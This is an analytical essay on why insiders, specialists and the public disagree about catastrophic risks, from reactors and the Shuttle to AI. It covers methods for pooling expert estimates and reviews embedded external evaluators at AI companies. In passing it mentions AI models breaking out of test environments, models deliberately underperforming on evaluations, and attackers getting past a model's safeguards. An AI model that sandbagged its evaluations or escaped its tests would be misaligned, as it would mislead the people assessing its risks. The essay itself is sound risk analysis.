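The AI researchers in the last row were off by nearly 30 years, so being an insider was not enough to make a forecast accurate. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

The company leaders' advantage may be narrower than it looks. They know what their unreleased models can do and how much computing power they have ordered, which helps with forecasts a year ahead but much less with forecasts for 2036. They also tend to predict fast progress, and Todd scored them over a period when progress was fast, so they might have scored worst over a slow one.

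Even real skill at forecasting AI progress covers only part of the question. Ignoring disasters caused by weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

Company leaders have a decent recent record on the first factor. The second depends on whether developers can control such systems, how governments react and how hard it is to kill billions of people. Todd's comparisons of test scores and revenue do not help predict any of these. Similarly, short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not predict beliefs about long-run risk.

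Even if company leaders are entirely right about speed, that would explain only part of the gap between Hubinger's estimate and that of LEAP's experts. When the experts assumed rapid progress, they gave a probability of 5% for 2050. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice that, for a worse outcome and an earlier date. The second factor must explain the rest of the gap.

Lehman's analysts were similarly better at projecting the losses from a housing crash than at judging how likely one was. The caution applies to sceptics as well. In 2025 Marcus wrongly dismissed a forecast of AI's success in mathematics as "pure fantasy", but that doesn't show he is wrong about extinction. It would be fairer to judge both sides on their predictions of how often models will break out of tests and how quickly their developers will notice.

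## How well selection, incentives and tacit knowledge explain the gaps

Insiders gave the higher estimate in some of the eight cases and the lower one in others. The table shows who disagreed, what has happened since, and which explanations fit best.

| Case | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | What happened | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | outside critics, then safety analysts | manufacturers and utilities | three core-melt accidents by 2011, more than the analysts implied and far fewer than the critics did | incentives |
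| Space Shuttle | working engineers, outside risk analysts | managers | two losses in 135 flights, close to the engineers' figure | incentives, tacit knowledge |
| 2008 financial crisis | a few investors and economists | bank analysts | house prices fell by more than 30% | incentives, mostly through sincere belief |
| Laboratory accidents and COVID-19 | risk specialists on accidents, experts on deaths | a virologist doing the work, laypeople | accident risk unresolved; deaths exceeded both groups' medians | incentives on accidents, ordinary knowledge on deaths |
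| Climate | natural scientists | economists | unresolved | framing, different training |
| 2022 tournament | specialists | superforecasters | long-run questions open; specialists less wrong about AI progress | selection, some inside knowledge |
| AI panels since 2025 | MIT's panel | LEAP's experts | unresolved | framing, selection |
| AI companies | some employees and executives | LEAP's experts, Nvidia's chief executive | unresolved | selection |

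Whether someone operates a technology or specializes in its risks predicts their estimate better than whether they are an insider. Risk specialists nearly always gave higher estimates than the managers or companies responsible for the technology. AI companies are the main exception, because some of their leaders also give high estimates.

It is easy to fit an explanation to a case, though, because anyone who knows how a dispute ended can usually find a motive or a blind spot that would explain it. Evidence from outside the eight cases is a better test.

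### Selection of people and of arguments

Selection can create a large gap even if nobody has special knowledge or a reason to lie. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of a new risk. A hundred of them put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30 of the worried hundred go on to study the risk for a living, and only 9 of the 900 do, the field has 39 specialists with a median estimate of 20%. The median among the 961 people outside it is 1%. The medians differ by a factor of 20, although nobody changed their mind after joining the field.

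The AI surveys show signs of this. In the 2022 tournament, experts were more than four times as likely as superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup, and LEAP's more broadly recruited experts later gave a much lower probability of an AI catastrophe. Political views may sort people too. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that growing concern about new technologies among some American elites was partly a stand-in for broader criticism of American society. If so, some people had partly made up their minds about reactors before they read anything technical about them, and the same could be true of people who found reactors reassuring.

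Selection explains the gap in the Shuttle case less well, because the engineers and managers had all chosen to work on the Shuttle. NASA might have promoted the people who were most comfortable with its risks, but there is no evidence either way in this case. Nobody in the eight cases ran the most direct test, which is to ask people for an estimate before they enter a field and again some years later.

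The forecaster Nuño Sempere says a similar filter applies to arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing reasons to worry about advanced AI, and no community has put the same effort into finding reasons not to worry. Salaries probably add to the imbalance, though he writes about effort rather than pay. Companies do pay lobbyists to oppose regulation, but that is a different job from working out whether extinction is plausible.

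Sempere quotes a colleague who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists greatly outnumber full-time critics of apologetics, so a visitor finds that one side has a prepared answer to everything. Similarly, a neuroscientist or engineer who finds the case for AI catastrophe absurd usually moves on to something else. Their first objections may be easy to rebut, but nobody knows how good their case would be if they spent years developing it.

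The colleague also points out that defenders of evolution once built up a similar stock of replies to creationists, and they were right. An imbalance of effort therefore makes the better-prepared side's wins weaker evidence than they feel to that side, but it isn't evidence that the side is wrong. Sempere himself puts the chance of doom at about 10%, so he is objecting to figures like 80% rather than to concern itself. He also admits that he may have made it impossible for any argument about AI itself to change his mind.

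One reply is that forecasting loses people too. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may leave to work on AI safety, which lowers the average estimate among those who remain. In the example of 1,000 people, this lowers the average estimate outside the field only from 2.9% to 2.4%, compared with 15.6% inside it. Departures affect a small group more, so they could have lowered the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap unless a large share of superforecasters changed careers.

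### Same profession, different employer

Insiders and outsiders both have obvious incentives, so comparing people with the same training but different employers is more informative than citing motives.

*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, compares the views of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology by where they worked. It is a short version of a 1992 article by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests predict effects on human health. But when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to trust it less than the others did.

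Prior beliefs could explain this pattern, although it looks like reasoning towards a convenient answer. Someone who already believes that most chemicals are safe has grounds to doubt a test that contradicts this, just as a doctor might repeat a surprising blood test. Members of the public showed the opposite pattern. They were as divided as the toxicologists about animal studies in general, but their trust rose sharply when a study found cancer. They had no chemicals to sell, so prior beliefs can evidently make people trust a method selectively even without a financial motive.

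*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, also found that those in industry had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than those in universities. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that the technical judgments of toxicologists in Canada varied with their affiliation, but also with their gender and general outlook on the world. Incentives can't fully explain these differences, since an employer doesn't determine a toxicologist's gender.

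*Politics and scientific expertise*, the American survey of scientists and engineers, found that respondents with different employers differed in how much risk they saw in nuclear power. They also differed in how willing they were to impose risks on people who had not consented, and in whether they thought society had to accept risks and sacrifices, which are values rather than estimates. A financial interest in nuclear power might lower someone's estimate of the danger, but it is less obvious why it would change their view of consent. People with different values may choose different employers, or people may absorb the values of their colleagues.

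All of these surveys compare different people at one time. Following the same toxicologists as they moved between industry and universities would show whether their risk estimates changed when they moved. Until someone does that, the employer studies show that judgments about risk differ between workplaces, but not how much of the difference the workplace itself causes.

### Lying, motivated belief and the choice of what to measure

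Incentives can lower an estimate in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. If insiders lie, their private behaviour should not match what they say in public. Securitisation managers bought homes during the boom, which counts against lying as the main explanation of the financial crisis. TEPCO came closer to concealment when it waited almost three years to give its regulator the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate.

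Motivated belief means believing something partly because it is convenient. People who sincerely believe a mistaken estimate should act on it even at their own expense, and the bankers' home purchases fit this prediction. NASA's managers may also have been sincere, although their figure of 1 in 100,000 began as a design objective. Outsiders can't easily distinguish motivated belief from an honest mistake. The clearest sign of motivated belief is that the errors repeatedly favour the people who make them, as they did in the industry's ratings of American reactor incidents.

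An organisation can also publish a low figure, without anyone believing anything false, by choosing what to measure. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that whoever defines risk controls which option looks safest. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study counted only early deaths when it compared reactors with meteorites. Fouchier calculated the risk for a single careful laboratory, while Klotz was interested in the risk from 30 laboratories over ten years. Even if every calculation had been correct, these choices would have given readers very different impressions of the risk.

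The AI risk figures that get the most attention measure different things. A company can report that its current model passed a safety test while an employee worries about a model the company has not yet built. The public may hear these as incompatible messages even if both the company and the employee are honest.

### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is too simple to assume, as people often do, that those closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorance breeds fear. MacKenzie, a sociologist, had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, where the question was how accurately a missile would hit its target.

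The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy had some doubts about it, and those who relied on it without producing it had fewer. Doubt was greatest among people alienated from the missile programme, such as supporters of bomber aircraft. A plot of doubt against distance from the work would start fairly high, dip in the middle to form the "certainty trough", and rise again at the far end.

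Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, explain why the dip might occur. The specialists in a scientific dispute, perhaps only a dozen people, keep hearing each other's counterarguments and are slow to become certain. Other scientists learn about it from journals, conversations and the media, which leave out most of the complications. People who have to decide also have little use for small uncertainties. A government either imposes a carbon tax or doesn't, and once it has acted, the remaining doubts are harder to maintain.

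The Shuttle fits this account well. Its engineers handled the damaged parts, while managers worked from summaries and needed a decision on whether to launch. CDO analysts similarly relied on securities whose weaknesses were better understood by mortgage analysts at their own banks. Other cases fit badly. Fouchier did the ferret experiments himself and was more confident of their safety than anyone else in the dispute. Rocketdyne's engineers, who built the Shuttle's main engines, gave an estimate far closer to management's than to the one from NASA's engineers.

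Superforecasters are an even bigger problem for the theory. They are far from AI research, so a simple curve would place them among the most doubtful, yet they gave lower probabilities of catastrophe than the specialists. A reading group's discussion, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), suggests a possible explanation. It objects that the curve's horizontal axis mixes distance from the work with political commitment. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, was further from missile testing than an engineer was, but he also favoured bombers. Superforecasters are distant from AI without being committed to a rival technology, so the trough predicts little about them.

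Doubt raises a very small estimate of risk but can lower a large one, as Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments does. So if the AI researchers closest to the work are the most unsure, we can't infer from that alone whether their estimates should be higher or lower than other people's.

### When does expertise improve a forecast?

If tacit knowledge explains the gaps, insiders should be more accurate in their own fields. The best-known evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which scored about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on subjects such as wars, economic growth and the stability of states. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that knowing a little could make a forecaster more reliable, but specialists did not do significantly better on their own region than non-specialists. Tetlock concluded that additional knowledge stops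 helping "disconcertingly quickly", and saw no reason to expect distinguished academics to beat attentive newspaper readers.

The book's study did not try to bring out the experts' best performance, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), although people often cite the book as proof that experts are no better than random guessing. The study had no public winners and losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. In a later tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did having them work in teams or prediction markets. Forecasting is therefore partly a separate skill, which a field's experts may never have practised.

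Tetlock's result also compares people who know a fair amount with people who know a great deal, so it doesn't mean that a beginner would do as well. His non-specialists were still experts in other fields. In the COVID-19 survey of April 2020, experts clearly beat laypeople, and in the 2022 tournament the educated public did far worse than both experts and superforecasters.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, propose more generally that experience should improve probability judgments if the question resembles the expert's normal work and the expert regularly finds out how earlier judgments turned out. Weather forecasters meet both conditions and are very well calibrated. Repetition alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of examples a week, but in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people, perhaps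 because they had no reason to pay attention.

Life insurance underwriters are a closer comparison to the cases here, since they assess the risk of death for a living. In an experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, underwriters and students estimated how often various events kill people. Both groups overestimated, and the students did no worse than the underwriters. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more likely one cause of death was than another. Their training may be part of the problem, because juniors learn to agree with their seniors. An underwriter who wrongly accepts a customer may also not find out for 20 years. Under these conditions, a whole profession could share an error for a long time.

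Helicopter pilots in the Turkish army get much better feedback. After an accident, investigators send every unit a report on its causes, and pilots discuss it among themselves. In *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004), 36 of the army's experienced pilots and 28 trainees rated how risky 13 kinds of incident were, from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots had flown for 2,412 hours on average and the trainees for 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school.

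The experienced pilots' ratings matched the actual frequency of the incidents more closely than the trainees' did. Their ratings were significantly lower than the trainees' for five of the 13 incidents, including bird strikes (30 against 46) and electrical failures (30 against 50), and four of those five were among the rarest. Experience seems to have both reduced fear and improved accuracy, which would help an operator answer a charge of complacency. But pilots with more flying hours also chose the riskier option more often in hypothetical scenarios, possibly because they were overconfident. Selection may also explain part of the difference, if nervous pilots left before reaching 2,000 hours.

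Nobody gets this kind of feedback about catastrophes. Shuttle engineers could see O-ring damage from many flights, but nobody had seen enough lost Shuttles to learn from experience how often one would be lost. An insider's tacit knowledge is therefore more credible on how a part behaves than on the chance that the whole system fails. Similarly, AI researchers get regular feedback on how models behave in tests, but none on how likely human extinction is.

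Outsiders can also acquire more of an insider's knowledge than the term "tacit" suggests. Collins and Evans later described "interactional expertise", which American Scientist sums up as being able to talk like an expert without being able to do the work. After long contact with physicists, Harry Collins could discuss gravitational waves well enough to pass as an expert, though he could neither run the experiments nor do the mathematics. The median sceptic in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament spent 80 hours on AI risk, which may have been enough to learn the arguments but not to see the field as its members do.

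Tacit skill can also keep a dispute from ending. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins explains that scientists can argue indefinitely about whether a repeated experiment disproves the original, because repeating it properly takes skill that nobody can fully write down. But an argument about the year 2100 can go on just as long without involving any tacit skill.

### How much of the gap could wording produce?

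Wording, thresholds and response formats account for much of the difference between published numbers. The MIT panel's highest average was about 70 times LEAP's figure for 2030, but matching the definitions of disaster more closely reduced the ratio to between 1.3 and 6. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as equal, that removes between three-fifths and nine-tenths of the gap. The odds-format experiment, which also added examples, changed the public's answers by far more.

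Untrained people may also be worse at using odds than probabilities. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which 36 students forecast events over the next two months, such as a fall in the pound. Of these students, 29 were better calibrated when they answered in probabilities than in odds. This is a reason to put less weight on the public's "1 in 30 million" for extinction by AI. It doesn't show that their earlier answer of 2% was any good, because nobody can check calibration on extinction.

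Wording explains much less when both groups answer the same question. It can't easily account for the eightfold gap on extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, where the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Even if the experts used only whole percentages and the superforecasters didn't, an expert who privately agreed with the superforecasters would have answered 0 or 1%. Rounding up to 1% would produce a factor of 2.6 at most, leaving a factor of three unexplained.

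Changing a question can also reveal a real disagreement. In 2023, answers to the 1,000-year question showed that the two sides differed largely about timing.

Experts and laypeople can also disagree because they understand a word differently. Neil and colleagues found that fewer than half of their respondents in Portland, Oregon, and fewer than a quarter in a national sample, recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make someone likely to get cancer. A toxicologist can infer little about the danger from the word "carcinogenic" without knowing the dose. Someone who takes the word to mean "will probably give you cancer" can therefore disagree strongly with a toxicologist before either has said how large they think the risk is.

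### Did experts and the public ever differ as much as people think?

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. According to Wright and colleagues, only one of the nine, Slovic's comparison, had measured whether experts were more accurate, and it included just 15 experts.

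The correlation between ratings and yearly deaths was 0.92 for those experts, where 1 would be a perfect match, and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups. But nobody had told the laypeople that yearly deaths were the standard, and some may have been rating how frightening or uncontrollable a hazard was. The hazards included nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans, so the 15 are very unlikely to have been experts on all of them.

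Even the direction of the difference depends on whether one compares scores or rankings. Participants gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it. The experts used a much wider range of numbers, so they gave higher scores than every lay group to 26 of the 30 activities. By that measure the experts were more worried, although they ranked nuclear power far lower than the students did.

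Many of the studies also compared groups that differed in more than expertise. In a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the fault that people feared would disable computers on 1 January 2000, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople. The experts were also more than twice as likely to be highly educated. Neil and colleagues found that men and better-educated people worried somewhat less about chemicals, so differences in sex and education may explain part of the apparent gap between experts and the public.

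Rowe and Wright's criticism applies most strongly to the old surveys about nuclear power. It applies less to the COVID-19 survey, whose researchers scored the forecasts and adjusted for age and gender, and it hardly applies to the Shuttle, where both sides were NASA staff. It doesn't show that experts and the public agree, only that most of the studies were too poorly designed to tell. Thomson and colleagues responded to the criticism by matching their pilots and trainees, and still found a difference.

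### Famous cases are mostly disasters

Reactor and Shuttle accidents, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 are well known because they did great harm. Writers rarely revisit projects that managers correctly called safe.

Leaving out the projects that avoided disaster can reverse the conclusion. Suppose insiders on 1,000 independent projects each put the chance of disaster at 1%, critics put it at 10%, and the insiders are exactly right. About ten projects will end in disaster. For each of these, the critics gave the outcome ten times the probability that the insiders did, so the ten together favour the critics by ten billion to one. A historian who studies only the disasters will therefore conclude, with great confidence, that the critics were right. Each of the other 990 projects favours the insiders by 1.1 to 1, but together they favour them by about 10⁴¹ to 1.

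The eight cases include a few overestimates of risk. Analysts were far too pessimistic about Apollo, the nuclear industry's critics overestimated the rate of core melts, if that is what they meant by risk, and investors spent 26 years expecting a stock market crash that did not come. These examples appear here only because they come from the history of something that did go wrong or from a survey that someone happened to repeat, and nobody knows how many others there are.

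Memory makes the problem worse. Jason Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Forecasters also have excuses when an event they predicted doesn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues list two common ones, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. A critic whose predicted disaster hasn't happened can use these excuses, but they don't help a manager whose rocket has exploded.

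Who counts as an expert can depend on how a dispute turns out. Collins and Evans call this the "expert's regress", in which people can agree on who the real experts were only after the dispute is over. Rajan looks like the expert on financial risk in 2005 because of the 2008 financial crisis. If house prices had levelled off, the officials who dismissed him might still be seen as the experts.

The absence of a catastrophe is also hard to interpret, because people act on warnings. Wright and colleagues repeat an example about a waiter who gives poor service to customers who look unlikely to tip, gets no tip, and takes this as proof of good judgment. A successful warning does the reverse, because preventing the harm removes the evidence that the warning was correct. Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000 after companies and governments had spent years repairing them, which would be expected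 whether the original danger was large or small.

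## How to weight insiders and outsiders in AI risk assessments

Selection, incentives and tacit knowledge help explain why insiders and outsiders disagree about AI, but an assessor still has to decide how to use their estimates. Assessors usually pool them, which means combining several probabilities into one with a stated formula. They tend to argue about which experts to trust, but the choice of formula can change the result just as much.

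### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

In the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. With p for each group's probability and w for its weight, and with weights that add up to 1, the simplest formula is the weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The main alternative is the weighted geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. With o = p / (1 − p),

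O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂, and then P = O / (1 + O)

With equal weights, the two formulas give

- average of probabilities: (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = about 10%
- geometric mean of odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.017, which is a probability of about 1.7%

| Weight on the concerned group | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
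| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

Changing the formula at equal weights has the same effect as keeping the average and cutting the concerned group's weight from 50% to 8%.

The case for the average is clearest when one group is right, the other adds nothing useful, and nobody can tell which is which. The right figure is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which averages to about 10%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that the geometric mean of odds can be incoherent. If exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each, the geometric mean gives every event 32.5%, for a total of only about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the answer for one event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

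The geometric mean handles new evidence better. Suppose an incident multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by five. Updating the weighted average of 10% gives 36%, whereas updating each group's estimate before averaging gives 28%. The geometric mean gives 8% in either order. *Support for geometric pooling* also cites proofs that, when experts start from the same prior beliefs, the weighted average can't match what an ideal reasoner would conclude from their opinions, except in trivial cases.

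Careless answers also distort averages. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that when the true probability is near zero, an estimate can be far too high but only slightly too low, so random error pulls the average towards 50%. In replies to the essay, forecasters report that both the geometric mean and the median have been more accurate than the average on Metaculus. That record covers only resolved questions, so it is weak evidence about how to pool probabilities for 2100.

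Very low answers have a large effect on the geometric mean. The most sceptical participant in the follow-up gave 0.0001%. Using that figure in place of 0.12% leaves the average at 10% but cuts the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.05%. Jensen Huang's 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, regardless of the other answers.

Whether an extreme answer deserves so much influence depends on where it came from. The replies to the essay include two examples with the same numbers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth wrongly says 1 in 10. In the second, people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine again guess 1 in 100 million, but the tenth says 1 in 10 because they looked up the sequence and found it in every known COVID-19 variant.

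The follow-up's participants had spent weeks on the same arguments, and most of their remaining disagreement came from two broad views of the world. If one of those views is roughly right, the average is the better formula. But the average gives the sceptics little influence, since at equal weights they can't bring it below 10%, however good their reasons. An assessor who publishes a pooled figure should at least print both medians beside it.

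### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights treat good and bad forecasters alike. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in the late 1980s, now called the classical model, that tests the experts first. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

1. Analysts write seed questions from the experts' own field, typically about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.
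2. For each question, every expert gives a median and a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the answer.
3. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. With ten questions, such an expert has a 26% chance of missing two or more answers, but only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing seven or more.
4. The information score is higher for narrower ranges.
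5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight, and the analysts choose the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best.
6. The analysts use these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions they actually care about.

For one seed question, food safety experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. An expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

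The answers to the real questions rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, updated the count to 42 of 49. They also shuffled answers among the experts on each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts.

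Performance weighting's advantage comes from narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-out questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier tests judged performance weighting by the same product of scores that sets its weights, which may have favoured it. Holding back some questions doesn't remove this problem, but a different measure gives some reassurance. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions.

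Asking for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' best guesses produced errors 46% larger than combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 65% larger than combining the ranges with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ranges, which an AI survey could do without any seed questions.

For AI catastrophe, it is hard to find seed questions that measure the right skill. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that questions that resolve quickly have debatable relevance to long-run risks. They suggest using groups of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the other signs. The first condition is hard to check for an outcome that has never happened, and AI test scores fail the second because they tend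 to rise together.

The 2022 tournament suggests that weighting the two camps by the accuracy of their short-run forecasts would give them roughly equal weight, because its most and least worried participants made very similar short-run forecasts. Using only the AI questions would favour the experts, while using only the questions on hydrogen prices and carbon removal would favour the superforecasters. Questions about how often models will break out of test environments would be better, though they too cover only part of the path to a catastrophe.

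### A different group for each step

An assessor can split the risk into steps and ask the best-placed group about each, which avoids choosing one set of weights for the whole risk. AI developers and outside evaluators see how models behave and fail. Specialists in a threat know which stages of an attack usually go wrong, and generalist forecasters are used to working with base rates.

The table shows how this might work for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid that kills more than 10,000 people by 2030. All the numbers are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

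| Step | Insiders | Generalists | Whose figure to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely available AI model can help with every stage of the attack | 60% | 30% | developers and evaluators |
| A hostile group can get past its safeguards | 40% | 40% | outside evaluators |
| Such a group tries | 80% | 30% | generalists |
| The attack causes a long blackout | 20% | 10% | grid security specialists |
| More than 10,000 people die | 50% | 25% | generalists |
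| All five | 1.9% | 0.09% | 0.36% |

The two groups never differ by more than a factor of 2.7 on a single step, but their totals differ by a factor of 21. Taking each figure from the group named in the last column gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.36%. Someone who thinks this is too low can say which step they dispute, which is much harder with a pooled figure. The estimate for safeguards comes from outside evaluators because a developer has an interest in rating its own safeguards highly.

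The weakest part of this division is asking the generalists to forecast social response. They are good at ordinary political forecasting, but there is no record of how well anyone predicts a society's reaction to an AI disaster. The specialists are also hard to find. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said few people know both a threat and AI well enough to estimate how one affects the other. They thought superforecasters could match specialists on some estimates, but were unsure whether those included how much an AI helps with a particular stage of a cyberattack.

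### Why multiplying steps can understate the risk

A chain covers only one route to disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.36%, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (1 − 0.0036)¹⁰, or 3.5%. Nobody can list every route, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models give only a lower bound. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it leaves out the correction risk analysts normally add for missing routes.

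Multiplying the chances of each step also goes wrong if forecasters estimate later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a disaster needs five steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. But suppose each step has an 80% chance if AI advances quickly and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, yet the chance of all five is now about 16%. Splitting the steps between groups makes this mistake more likely, because a forecaster estimating the fourth step has to imagine a world in which AI has already surprised people at each of the first three.

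Murray and colleagues describe an even broader problem. Evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform on their tests. In either case, all the chains that rely on those tests would produce estimates that are too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also produce an estimate that is too high. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to zero, even when that is warranted, so a chain of five "at least 10%" answers can make something practically impossible look merely unlikely. Comparing the chain's result with a direct estimate from the same people is an easy check for both errors.

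### How current assessments use experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

For one of the nine risk models, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to make estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them. A typical question named the hardest test task an AI could solve and asked how likely a criminal group with that AI was to develop a certain kind of malware. The method gives superforecasters a different job, probing the experts' reasoning during the discussion. Building one risk model this way can take experts a month of part-time work, so the researchers used AI models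 as simulated experts for the other eight.

The method gives every expert equal weight and averages their probability distributions, which is the first of the two pooling formulas. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. In seven of the nine models, 2025 AI systems already increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

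European rules already include something similar. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods, and that nobody agrees on what they are. Independent outside evaluators should also test the models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A company could meet both duties and still choose its own experts and pooling formula.

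Outside review in the United States depends on a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators, made by the AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

### Outsiders with inside access

An assessor usually has to trade knowledge against independence, because the people who know an AI system best tend to work for the company that sells it. Embedded evaluators weaken this trade-off because they work inside the company with some of an employee's access, but another organisation employs them.

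Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't assess risk adequately by testing only finished models. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began much earlier in a model's development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and hold no shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

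The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Insiders and outsiders who had seen much of the same private evidence therefore disagreed only in part. This fits the idea that unequal information causes some of the usual disagreement, though this is one case and nobody recorded what METR's staff thought before they saw the evidence.

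Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. The public now has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is really independent.

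Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. These are fair objections to calling METR a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, since METR did publish a disagreement with Anthropic.

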